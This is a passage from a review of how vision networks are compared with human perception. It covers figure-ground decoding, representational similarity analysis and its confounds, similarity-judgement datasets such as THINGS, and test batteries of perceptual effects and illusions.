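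### Figure and ground

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern of activation that distinguished objects from backgrounds in ordinary photographs, then looked for it in drawings of convex and concave regions. In a masked autoencoder, the convex regions had the activations typical of objects. Adding a border around the drawing reversed this in one of three examples, as it might for a person. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) also studied the effect of convexity, by changing the network's internal workings.

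*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a larger test, of 25 transformers. The researchers trained linear decoders to classify patches of photographs as figure or ground, and the best classified 98 per cent of patches correctly. Decoders for untrained networks did much worse. The researchers then replaced the textures of the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. Many decoders lost hardly any accuracy, so the networks' embeddings must have contained information about shape. Decoders for networks trained to recognise objects generally lost more, though the DeiT III family was an exception.

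The same decoders were then tested, without further training, on artificial pictures that each isolated one cue. When one region completely surrounded another, many decoders almost always classified the inner region as the figure. Most also tended to classify convex regions as the figure. The decoders showed some bias towards stripes with parallel edges, but simple rules based on size or position could explain much of it. Symmetry had no clear effect, and psychologists disagree about how much it affects what people see as the figure.

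These preferences may come partly from the decoders. Each training photograph showed one dominant object, which the background would often surround. A decoder could therefore learn to classify surrounded regions as figure, even if the network itself did not link the two. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot show whether a network uses the information for anything else. They also made no direct comparison with people.

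On natural photographs, figure-ground information usually peaked around the middle layers. On the artificial pictures, decoders for the early layers performed near chance. These results fit the idea that a visual system separates objects from their background before it identifies them, and they contrast with the late grouping effects that Biscione and Bowers found.

### New networks or new tests

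The later studies report better results for networks, partly because training has improved. On the two-dot task, accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent with the original DINO method to 91.9 per cent with DINOv3, and larger training sets brought a similar benefit in the contour experiment.

But the choice of test matters at least as much. Transformers trained with the original DINO method were among the least human-like networks in the dot-pattern study, yet they beat every network trained on labels in the two-dot study. Convolutional networks trained on labels did best with dot patterns and worst with photographs. Better training cannot explain this reversal. The newer tests also rank networks differently. DINOv2 did much better than a masked autoencoder on the two-dot task, but clearly worse on the layout test by Li and colleagues.

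The two kinds of dot experiment measure different things. Pomerantz's figures differ only in arrangement, and Biscione and Bowers compared whole embeddings without training a decoder. In a photograph, two patches of a dog usually share colour and fur, and a network that has learned about dogs can represent both as parts of one dog. People also use such knowledge to group what they see, so the two-dot task is a fair test of how people perceive objects in scenes, but a poor test of whether a network groups by proximity or continuity without other cues. To find out whether newer training has changed how networks respond to proximity and continuity alone, researchers would have to run networks such as DINOv3 on Pomerantz's original figures.

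A network may have some grouping abilities and lack others. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested closure and grouping by similarity in vision-language models and found that human-like grouping in one task did not carry over to others.

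## Comparing human and network similarity judgements

Most of the experiments so far test for one effect at a time, such as closure or proximity, with pictures made for the purpose. Researchers can also take a varied collection of pictures, ask people how similar the pictures are, and check whether a network places pictures close together when people judge them similar. This method needs no hypothesis about a particular cue, and it works with ordinary photographs. But when a network agrees with people, it is harder to tell why.

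### Collecting the judgements

The most direct method is to ask people to rate similarity on a numerical scale. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) had people rate pairs of animal photographs from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar). The 120 photographs formed 7,140 pairs, and ten people rated each pair, for a total of 71,400 ratings from 209 participants. They measured similarity in the network as the inner product of the two photographs' embeddings, which is cosine similarity without the correction for overall activation strength.

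Rating every pair soon becomes impractical, because ten times as many pictures form about a hundred times as many pairs. Arranging pictures on a screen is faster, since placing 16 of them gives 120 distances at once. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) used data from 16 people who arranged 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artificial objects, placing similar objects close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The first trial showed all 92 pictures. Later trials showed about 16 each, which a program selected because there was still little evidence about how similar they were. Participants had to use the whole area every time, so only the relative distances within a trial were meaningful, and the program rescaled the trials before averaging them. For the network, the dissimilarity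 of two pictures was the squared Euclidean distance between their embeddings.

In the third method, people choose the odd one out of three pictures, which requires no rating scale. Some triplets are easy (cat, dog, candelabra) and others are ambiguous (knife, table, candelabra). In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) simulated this choice by calculating the cosine similarity of all three pairs. The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

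### Representational similarity analysis

Odd-one-out choices can be scored as right or wrong, but ratings and arrangements need another kind of comparison because nothing in a person's arrangement of pictures corresponds to a particular unit in the network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing two tables. One lists how dissimilar people find each pair of pictures, and the other lists how far apart the network's embeddings are for the same pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between the tables.

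Here is an invented example with three pictures and therefore three pairs.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Rank | Network dissimilarity | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and poodle | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Poodle and sheep | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf and sheep | 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation, which *The topology of representational geometry* describes as a common choice in brain-imaging studies, uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs, then

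ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

Because only the order counts, the two tables can use different units, and twice the distance in the network need not mean twice the dissimilarity for a person. But the score of 0.5 alone doesn't show that the network places the poodle closer to the sheep than to the wolf, perhaps because of the poodle's woolly coat.

Three pairs are too few, because the correlation can then take only four values. The 92 pictures give 4,186 pairs, but these are not independent because each picture appears in 91 of them. Jozwik and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each participant and treated the participants as the sample.

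### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of their shared judgements would not score 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could reach with the available data.

Researchers can estimate the noise ceiling by leaving out one participant and checking how well the average of the others predicts that person's similarity judgements. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, did this for arrangements of 92 objects, and their best network reached 62.1 per cent of the ceiling. They call this estimate a lower bound because an average over a limited number of people is noisy.

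Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2019), in *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition*, instead estimated the ceiling by correlating the judgements of one half of their 42 participants with those of the other half, as Adeli and colleagues did with reaction times. This gave a ceiling of 0.50. People had to decide whether two pictures showed the same unfamiliar object, and the proportion of correct answers served as the dissimilarity of the pair. One model of shape correlated with the judgements at 0.30, which corresponds to 9 per cent of the variance. The ceiling corresponds to 25 per cent, so the model explained more than a third of the variance that it could have explained.

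Researchers estimate the ceiling for odd-one-out choices by asking many people about the same triplet. If 60 per cent choose one picture, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, a model can match at most 60 per cent of the choices on that triplet, which it does by always giving the most popular answer.

### Reweighting the features of a network

Peterson and colleagues first compared the human ratings with the unmodified embeddings of three networks trained on ImageNet, then fitted the embeddings to the ratings. The table gives the share of variance explained, R². CaffeNet is a version of AlexNet.

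| | Original features | Reweighted features |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The original features did much better than hand-designed image features from before deep learning, which explained less than 1 per cent. But the original features missed the main structure of the human data. VGG-16 placed zebras next to other zebras, for example, but lost most of the major divisions between kinds of animals.

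The fitting gives each feature its own weight. The similarity of pictures i and j becomes

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk,

where f_ik is the activation of feature k for picture i and w_k is the weight of that feature. If all the weights are 1, this is the original inner product. Suppose a layer has two features and gives picture A the values (2, 1), B the values (2, 0) and C the values (0, 1). A's similarity is 4 to B and 1 to C. With weights of 0.1 and 2, the similarities become 0.4 and 2, so A is now more similar to C. The embeddings have not changed at all.

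Fitting VGG-16 involves 4,096 weights but only 7,140 pairs, so a good fit could easily be accidental. Peterson and colleagues penalised large weights and tested the result on ratings left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the features, the same procedure explained less than 1 per cent of the variance.

Jozwik and colleagues point out that Peterson and colleagues tested their weights on left-out ratings, while the pictures themselves could still appear in the fitting data. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, and with a sixth of the pairs left out, about 99 of those would still be in the fitting data on average. The 0.84 therefore does not measure how well the weights work for new animals. Jozwik and colleagues left out eight pictures at a time, and their improvements were less impressive. Reweighting helped most of the late layers but made no difference to the early and middle ones,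 or made them worse. The stricter test is one possible reason, but their pictures also covered a wider range of objects and had plain grey backgrounds.

### Networks against lists of features and categories

To find out what a network scoring below the ceiling lacks, Jozwik and colleagues compared AlexNet and VGG-16 with models that involve no image processing. Fifteen people described the 92 pictures, once by visible features ("eye", "red", "curved") and once by categories ("face", "animal"). Another 14 people judged which descriptions applied to which pictures. The researchers merged descriptions that nearly always occurred together, which left 120 feature dimensions and 114 category dimensions. They then fitted these to the similarity judgements in the same way as they had fitted the network layers.

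In both networks, the last layer matched the judgements best. AlexNet's last layer did better than every feature model. VGG-16's did better than the separate models of parts, colours, textures and contours, but not better than all the features combined. The category models beat every layer of both networks and came close to the noise ceiling, except for the model of narrow categories such as "great dane", which predicted the judgements poorly. Adding a network layer to the full category model did not improve it, so the layers seem to have contained nothing useful for these judgements beyond what the categories already covered.

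The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because people supplied the category labels. A network has to detect an animal from the pixels, whereas the category model starts with that information. The category model therefore shows what the judgements depend on but is not a rival theory of vision. The participants' own accounts are consistent with it. Of the 16 participants, 15 said they had arranged the pictures by category, and most added that they had used shape and colour within the categories.

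VGG-16 classified photographs much more accurately than AlexNet but was no better at predicting people's similarity judgements. Peterson and colleagues had found that VGG-16 did predict such judgements better, so at this stage it was unclear whether networks that classify more accurately also match human similarity judgements more closely.

### Whether a fitted network is still the same network

Mehrer and colleagues chose not to reweight features. They argue that a good model should have the same mixture of features as the system it represents, and that reweighting lets a model with a different mixture do well anyway. For example, suppose a layer has 4,095 units for surface texture and one that responds to animals. Before reweighting, almost any two furry things would be close together in its embedding. After reweighting, the single animal unit could dominate, and the layer would appear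 to group objects much as people do.

Peterson and colleagues see judging similarity as a task that, like classification, needs its own feature weights. A classifier's final layer already multiplies each feature by a weight to choose a label, so the equal weights in the original comparison are not the ones the network uses.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. The original score measures how a layer is organised when every unit counts equally. The fitted score, like a decoder, measures only whether the layer contains the information that people use. Peterson and colleagues' own results show that the two can conflict. Reweighting the VGG-16 features to best match human similarity judgements lowered their classification score on 1,740 new photographs of 19 kinds of animals from 0.94 to 0.89.

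### The THINGS data and what predicts agreement

Early studies used about a hundred pictures and a few networks. The THINGS collection made much larger comparisons possible. It covers 1,854 kinds of objects, chosen because they have an English name and are easy to identify in a photograph. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 people, and a later version has 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. The later version covers less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible triplets of objects. The researchers also collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and used them to estimate a noise ceiling of 67.22 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

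Muttenthaler and colleagues used the first version to test many networks. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099). Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Different architectures trained in the same way agreed with people to about the same degree, even when their ImageNet accuracy differed considerably.

Training made more difference. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives (the quantities that training is meant to improve) had clearly different scores. Among the self-supervised methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 did better than three others that were more accurate on ImageNet. All five methods train a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photograph, but SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. This may not be why they did better, since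 the comparison covers only five methods.

The researchers also fitted the embeddings to human choices. Instead of one weight per feature, they used a full table of weights, W, which can mix every feature with every other. For a layer with 4,096 units, that is almost 17 million numbers. If S_12 is the similarity of pictures 1 and 2 after the transformation, the model gives the following probability that people will see these two as the closest pair and choose picture 3 as the odd one out:

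p = exp(S_12) / (exp(S_12) + exp(S_13) + exp(S_23)).

The fitting adjusts W to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. Such a flexible transformation needs a strict test, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used separate objects for fitting and testing. They also applied the weights to two sets of arrangement data from other laboratories, and agreement again rose substantially. This largely answers the objection to the test by Peterson and colleagues. The networks' scores before and after fitting correlated at 0.774, so the fitting did not simply erase the differences between them.

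After fitting, the networks trained on captions or on about 3 billion labelled images did best, at 60 to 61.5 per cent. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to the human choices, reached about 64 per cent, but it does not process images and cannot predict choices about new ones. The best networks covered about 83 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling, and VICE covered about 90 per cent. The caption-trained networks agreed with people about equally well, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more images alone would close the gap. They tested networks from 2022 or earlier, so newer training methods may have narrowed it.

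Mehrer and colleagues built the photograph collection ecoset to match the categories that people talk about. They trained ten copies each of two architectures, and the copies trained on ecoset agreed with human arrangements better than those trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues, however, found that ecoset networks agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did. The test pictures may explain part of the contradiction, because the 92 objects that Mehrer and colleagues used include many human faces and bodies. Ecoset has categories for men, women and children, whereas ImageNet has no category for humans.

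### The dimensions behind a choice

The percentage of matching choices cannot show which properties a network and a person agree about. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner and colleagues therefore also compare the dimensions behind the choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained why people had put two of the pictures together. VICE describes each picture with 45 dimensions, many of which are easy to name, such as "animal" or "vehicle". The networks represented animals and food well but did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Networks trained only on ImageNet made many mistakes about sports equipment even where people's choices were very consistent, while those trained on captions or on the 3 billion labelled images made almost none. A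 tennis racket and a football look quite different, so their connection may be easier to learn from text or from a wider range of photographs.

However, more varied training did not always help. For vehicles, the caption-trained networks were among the worst before fitting, and some ResNets trained on labels were the best.

### Training networks to agree with people

Researchers have also used human choices to try to improve the network itself. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues began with a transformation fitted only to these choices. They note that three random objects rarely belong to the same narrow category, so the choices mainly reflect broad categories such as animals and tools. A transformation that fits the choices well will emphasise those categories over finer differences. This could also explain why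 Peterson and colleagues' reweighted features were worse at telling animals apart, although the ratings in that study compared animals only with other animals.

The remedy was an objective with two parts. One part rewards agreement with human choices, which moves whole groups of pictures. The other rewards keeping each picture close to its neighbours in the original embedding, which preserves the arrangement within each group. According to the summary in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the resulting embeddings agreed better with human choices and did better on several computer-vision tasks.

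Training a network on human similarity judgements is useful engineering, but it limits what researchers can learn from it about human vision. The network's agreement with people on similar judgements is no longer a discovery, because it was trained to match them. If a network trained on photographs without such judgements groups objects as people do, something about the photographs or the training may explain the grouping.

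### Odd-one-out choices with textures

The odd-one-out task can also test how things look, if the pictures contain no recognisable objects. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* used 200-millisecond displays that each combined two of four kinds of texture: photographs and three kinds of synthetic texture derived from them. One synthetic kind reproduced the photograph's Gram matrices in VGG-19, another was grey and kept some of the larger structure, and the third was a coarse pattern of black and white squares.

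People easily picked out the coarse pattern but often confused the other three kinds. The researchers then examined whether four networks also represented those three kinds as similar. They compared two sets of embeddings, A and B, for example those of the photographs and those of their synthetic versions. For every picture in A, they found its nearest neighbour and looked up how near the corresponding picture was in B. A rank of 1 means that it was also the nearest there. The measure, called information imbalance, is

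imbalance = (2 / N²) × the sum of these ranks,

where N is the number of pictures, here 5,640. It is almost zero if every picture keeps its nearest neighbour and about 1 if the ranks are random.

In three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, a network trained to generate images), the photographs and the two more realistic synthetic kinds had closely matching neighbours, and the coarse pattern matched them less well. This resembles the human errors, and the correlations with human accuracy were high and statistically significant. In VGG-19, no two kinds had much in common, and the correlation was not significant.

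The researchers suggest that the transformer architecture is the main reason, but the evidence for this is weak. Each correlation is based on only six points, because four kinds of texture form six pairs. VGG-19 was the only convolutional network, and it also differed from the others in its training task. The assumed link between the network measure and human performance is also indirect, because people had to tell apart textures from a single class, "braided", whereas the network measure compared the arrangement of thousands of textures from 47 classes. A convolutional network trained like DINOv2 would be a better test of the architecture's role.

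### When shape and texture vary together

The main objection to RSA is that two systems can have matching tables even though they use different properties of the pictures. A high score and a well-estimated noise ceiling don't rule this out. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of balloons, light bulbs and dogs. A glossy balloon and a light bulb have similar shapes and surfaces, and a dog differs from them in both respects. If people judge the pictures only by shape and a network compares them only by surface, both tables will put the balloon and the bulb together and the dog far away.

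Shape and texture often vary together in ordinary photographs. A cat, for example, is closer to a dog than to an aeroplane in both outline and surface. The representational similarity analysis (RSA) score would therefore not show that a network was using only texture.

To show that this can happen in real networks, Dujmović and colleagues trained copies of VGG-16 on small photographs from ten categories. One copy learned from the normal photographs. The others learned from photographs with a single coloured pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the category. These copies relied only on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly when it was present and little better than chance when it was absent.

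For one copy, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the normal network's embedding also had pixels far apart in the picture. When the test pictures contained the pixels, this copy's RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions had no relation to the normal network's distances, or the opposite relation. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a "mimic effect". They also describe a second problem, the "modulation effect", in which the score for the same two systems can change greatly with the choice of test pictures.

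Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys gave similar results, with a small patch in place of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures.

In these two experiments, the researchers chose the positions using one system's distances, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment removed this advantage because they placed the pixels only according to the category hierarchy, with animate things near one another, inanimate things elsewhere, and faces and bodies in their own clusters. The resulting network matched human brain data as well as a network trained on normal photographs did. Any property that follows the same hierarchy, including texture or colour, could in principle produce such a match.

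These experiments compared networks with other networks and with brains, not with similarity judgements. But the objection should apply to judgements at least as strongly, because people sort objects largely by category. A network could match the broad categories for many reasons. Muttenthaler and colleagues found agreement across several datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems if all the datasets contain the same broad categories.

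Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that such a confound explains any published score. Some evidence suggests that RSA can be fairly resistant to confounds. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to classify artificial pictures by one property, such as shape. Even when texture was quite strongly correlated with shape, RSA most strongly reflected the property that the network had learned. This confound was milder than the one in the pixel experiments, where the researchers matched the distances between categories as well as the categories.

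RSA can also give misleading similarity scores for systems that do the same task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks, each trained to report two properties of its input. Networks trained on the same two properties should have been the most similar, followed by those that shared one. The scores departed substantially from this pattern because networks represent some of the properties they compute more strongly than others. A low score therefore does not prove that two systems work differently.

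### Separating the possible explanations

If researchers can name the competing explanations, they can use statistics to partly separate them. Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested whether people compare objects by their "skeleton", the set of lines running through the middle of each part. They compared a skeleton model with AlexNet and three other models of vision. Taken one at a time, all five models predicted people's judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.32.

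Similar correlations do not mean that the models explain the same part of the data. The researchers therefore calculated how much each model added to the rest:

unique contribution = variance explained by all models − variance explained by all models except this one.

Together the five models explained 20.5 per cent of the variance. The skeleton model alone contributed 6.6 percentage points of this, more than any other model. So although AlexNet's correlation was about as high as the skeleton model's, this did not mean that AlexNet had captured what the skeleton model measured.

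This method can remove only the influence of explanations that someone has thought to include. In natural photographs, the confound may be unknown and present in every picture, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can then completely eliminate it. Testing on left-out pictures does not help, because they contain the same confound. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries in the picture set as another possible confound.

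Another remedy is to replace one of the complex systems in the comparison with a clear hypothesis. A researcher can make a table of the distances expected if only shape mattered, and another for texture, then compare people and the network with each table. This works only if the two tables differ, which again depends on the pictures.

The most direct solution is therefore to change the pictures. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that researchers will have to manipulate images experimentally to remove the confounds. In the example with the balloon, the bulb and the dog, adding a woollen ball would be enough, because it is shaped like the balloon but has a surface closer to the dog's. Cue-conflict images apply the same idea to whole categories.

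Even a well-chosen set of pictures cannot fully show how a network works. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of units can make two systems look alike, and that the usual measures cannot distinguish shared circuits from matching overall output. The woollen ball could show that a network compares objects by shape, but not how it computes shape.

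## Illusions, colour, faces and other perceptual effects

The balloon, the light bulb and the woollen ball test one property, and a network can pass a single test by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation if the network passes a battery, a collection of tests for many known human effects. If a network that works nothing like human vision had an even chance of passing each test, it would pass 13 independent tests only about once in 8,000 attempts (2^13 = 8,192).

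A battery is useful only if a network can fail it. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher Mayo (2026) explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of showing the claim to be false. She discusses work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that many reported similarities between networks and people have never been tested in a way that could easily have shown them to be false. His group has also raised specific objections to four of the human-like results in the battery below.

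### Thirteen effects in one network

Jacob and colleagues tested VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and an untrained copy of it. They based most of the tests on human perception and a few on recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Nine of the tests use a general form of their mirror-image index,

index = (d_1 − d_2) / (d_1 + d_2),

where d_1 is the distance that is larger in people or monkeys. A positive index therefore matches the biological result. An effect counted as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer.

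| Effect | d_1 (larger) | d_2 (smaller) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror confusion | object and its upside-down reflection | object and its left-right reflection | no | yes |
| Thatcher effect | upright face, normal and with eyes and mouth flipped | the same two faces turned upside down | no | no |
| Relative size | one part grows, the other shrinks | both parts grow or shrink together | yes | yes |
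| Surface invariance | a pattern and the surface beneath it change in opposite ways | pattern and surface change in the same way | no | no |
| 3D shape | drawings of two boxes in different orientations | flat drawings with the same difference in lines | no | no |
| Occlusion | flat control shapes with an equivalent difference | a square beside a disc, and one overlapping it | no | no |
| Depth ordering | flat control shapes with an equivalent difference | square in front of disc, and disc in front of square | no | no |
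| Object parts | whole object, and object cut at an unnatural place | whole object, and object cut at a natural joint | no | no |
| Global advantage | only the large shape differs | only the small shapes differ | yes | no |

The trained VGG-16 passed the other four tests, which used different measures. They covered Weber's law, the effect of an unusual background, the averaging of responses to several objects, and "correlated sparseness". In correlated sparseness, neurons that respond to only a few shapes also respond to only a few textures. The untrained network passed only the sparseness test.

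The trained VGG-16 passed 6 of 13 tests, about as many as coin tosses would give. But AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 passed and failed the same tests, except that GoogLeNet showed the Thatcher effect, and chance cannot explain this agreement. The list of effects is therefore more informative than the total.

### Weber's law

Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting value. It is as easy to tell a line of 1 cm from one of 2 cm as to tell 2 cm from 4 cm. Jacob and colleagues applied the law to larger differences too, by checking whether the embedding distances between bars followed the absolute or the relative difference in length. For bars of lengths L_i and L_j, the relative difference is

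|L_i − L_j| / ((L_i + L_j) / 2).

The two pairs of lines differ in length by 1 cm and 2 cm, but the relative difference is 0.67 in both. The index is r_rel − r_abs, the correlation of the embedding distances with relative differences minus their correlation with absolute differences. In VGG-16 it was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones. Jacob and colleagues suggest that a network that has to recognise objects at any size must represent features relative to their surroundings.

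Bowers's group objects that the human data were search times, whereas the network data were distances. They also note that the effect arises early in human vision but late in the network, and that the network showed it for length but not for brightness. The first objection applies to almost every test that relies on a linking assumption. The objection about brightness is more serious, because people follow the law for many kinds of magnitude. Jacob and colleagues themselves describe the brightness results as highly inconsistent, with VGG-16 following the law at low intensities but not at high ones.

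The index also doesn't show how well either measure fits. Correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 give an index of 0.10, but so do correlations of 0.40 and 0.30, which would mean that the network hardly follows any law of length.

### Faces, reflections and backgrounds

The Thatcher effect takes its name from a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. A face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque when upright, but almost normal when the whole picture is inverted. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the normal and altered faces gives an index of exactly zero for the effect, because inverting both pictures doesn't change the distance between them.

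Jacob and colleagues tested for the Thatcher effect with 20 faces. In VGG-16, the index of the effect was positive in some middle and later layers, then slightly negative in the last two. In VGG-face, which has the same architecture but was trained to identify people, the index rose steadily and stayed high. The paper's abstract lists the effect among those that appear after training on objects, but only one of the five object-trained networks showed it under the paper's own rule, which uses the last layer. The evidence that the effect appears after training on faces is much stronger.

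In people, the effect is stronger for faces than for similar changes to other objects, and Bowers's group objects that the study did not test this. The result might also have a simpler explanation, since a network that has learned only from upright faces might represent all inverted faces as similar, which would shrink the distance between any two of them. Comparing the distance between two ordinary faces when both are upright and when both are inverted would show whether the flipped eyes and mouth matter at all.

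Mirror confusion appeared in all five trained networks. The test included a copy of each object turned by 90 degrees, so the result could not come just from objects being tall or wide. Bowers's group gives this result little weight, because people and networks both see left-right reflections far more often than upside-down ones. Dogs, for example, face either left or right but are seldom on their backs. Almost any system that learns from such experience would show the effect. That may well be why people show it too, but if so, the match is little evidence that people and networks work alike in other respects.

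The researchers tested the effect of backgrounds with 40 objects, each shown in a likely and an unlikely setting, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. The unlikely setting reduced VGG-16's accuracy by 27 per cent when only its top label counted and by 20 per cent when any of its top five labels counted. In two earlier studies, people's accuracy fell by 14 and 13 per cent. Bowers's group considers networks far more dependent on context than people are, and Jacob and colleagues also conclude that the effect is larger in networks. Accuracy fell for both people and the network, but a network that recognised objects partly by their backgrounds would produce the same result.

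### Effects that training did not produce

People quickly find a drawn box that is oriented differently from the others, but they are slow when the lines differ in the same way but form a flat figure. VGG-16 showed no such advantage for boxes in any layer. Its occlusion index was negative throughout, although it came closer to zero in the later layers of the trained network. For object parts, the index was positive in the middle layers and then turned negative. Jacob and colleagues suggest that networks might need to be trained on other tasks, such as judging three-dimensional shape, to show these effects.

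Training removed one human-like effect, the global advantage, in which people notice a change in a large shape sooner than a change in the small shapes that make it up. The test used 49 pictures, combining each of seven large shapes with each of seven small ones. The untrained network placed pictures farther apart when their large shapes differed than when their small shapes did, but after training the small shapes mattered more. Jacob and colleagues speculate that ImageNet rewards attention to detail because about 90 of its 1,000 categories are dogs. They propose testing this by training the same architecture on very different kinds of object.

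All five networks are older convolutional designs trained on labels, so newer networks may not fail in the same way. Some later transformers, for example, do much better on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, which also depend on overall arrangement.

### Colour

None of the 13 tests concerns colour. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with people's judgements of colour similarity from an online survey. The simplest pictures were squares of a single colour and vertical stripes in two colours. Others were "colorgrams", each the average of the first 100 Google image results for a common English word. The researchers also used 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection.

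The main comparison covered a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained to classify images, and a convolutional network trained for style transfer. The researchers grouped the pictures by their embeddings and checked whether pictures in the same group had similar colours. They then tested how well the embeddings predicted the survey answers.

A much simpler program, built as a benchmark, predicted the human judgements better than any of the networks. It uses wavelets, which are small wave-shaped filters that measure how a picture varies at different scales, and describes each picture with 48 numbers, compared with 512 for the ResNet. The style-transfer network came closest to it, perhaps because copying a painting's style requires colour. The main version of the wavelet program used a colour scale designed to match human perception, but the program did almost as well with the ordinary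 red, green and blue values that the networks receive.

Nadler and colleagues also tested each layer of a convolutional classifier. None predicted the judgements well, though the deeper layers did better than the early ones. This fits ResNet-50's small loss of accuracy on grey photographs, since training puts little pressure on such a network to organise pictures by colour. The network may still encode colour in a few units, which a comparison of whole embeddings can miss.

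### MindSet: Vision

The toolbox by Biscione and colleagues is a larger battery that other researchers can run and modify. It covers 30 findings in three groups: low-level and mid-level vision (including Weber's law and grouping), illusions, and shape and object recognition. Most of the ready-made sets have about 5,000 pictures per condition, and the code can produce more with different sizes, colours or backgrounds. The toolbox's readouts are class labels, embedding similarity and decoders.

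Biscione and colleagues ran nine of the 30 experiments on 15 networks, most of them newer than the ones Jacob and colleagues studied.

| Experiment | Readout | Human-like result? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing partly hidden shapes | similarity | yes |
| Features that survive a change of viewpoint | similarity | yes |
| Relations between parts | similarity | no |
| Müller-Lyer illusion (length) | decoder | mostly no |
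| Ebbinghaus illusion (circle size) | decoder | mixed |
| Jastrow illusion (arc size) | decoder | mostly yes |
| Three sets of altered object pictures | class label | well below people, who exceed 90 per cent |

In the second experiment, people notice a change from straight to curved more readily than a change in the amount of curvature, because a straight edge looks straight from almost any angle. In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical arcs looks larger. Most networks' decoders also estimated that the lower arc was larger, but some estimates were about ten times the true value. In those cases, the agreement with people is weak evidence of a human-like illusion.

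The first result seems to contradict the failed occlusion test. In the toolbox, the embedding of a complete shape was closer to that of a partly covered shape than to that of a shape with a notch cut out. The networks were newer, and the control pictures were different. Jacob and colleagues also required the effect to appear in the last layer, whereas Biscione and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, which made some matches look more consistent than they were.

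The toolbox contains no human data, so it can test the direction of an effect but not its size. Biscione and colleagues argue that the effects are well established in people, and that a single human dataset for each one would encourage researchers to compete for a high score instead of designing new experiments.

### What an illusion in a network could mean

Imprecise measurement alone can make a network show the same illusion as a person, even though the mistake brings the network no obvious benefit. Shared illusions are therefore weaker evidence of human-like vision than they appear. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-pointing fins at its ends looks longer than an equal line whose fins fold back over it. Suppose, as an invented example, that both lines are 100 pixels long and the outward fins add 15 pixels at each end, so the figures are 130 and 100 pixels wide. A network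 that could not separate the line from its fins might average the line's length and the figure's width. It would then estimate 115 pixels for the line with outward fins and 100 for the other, an error in the same direction as the human illusion.

In the test by Biscione and colleagues, most of the networks did not even show this. The readout may be part of the reason. The decoders learned to estimate the length of a line from pictures in which the line and the fins were scattered, so training favoured ignoring the fins. That could remove an averaging error still present in the network's own layers. Biscione and colleagues also cite a 2022 conference paper by Hongtao Zhang, Zhen Li and Shinichi Yoshida that reports the illusion in a higher layer of an object-recognition network, so the question remains open.

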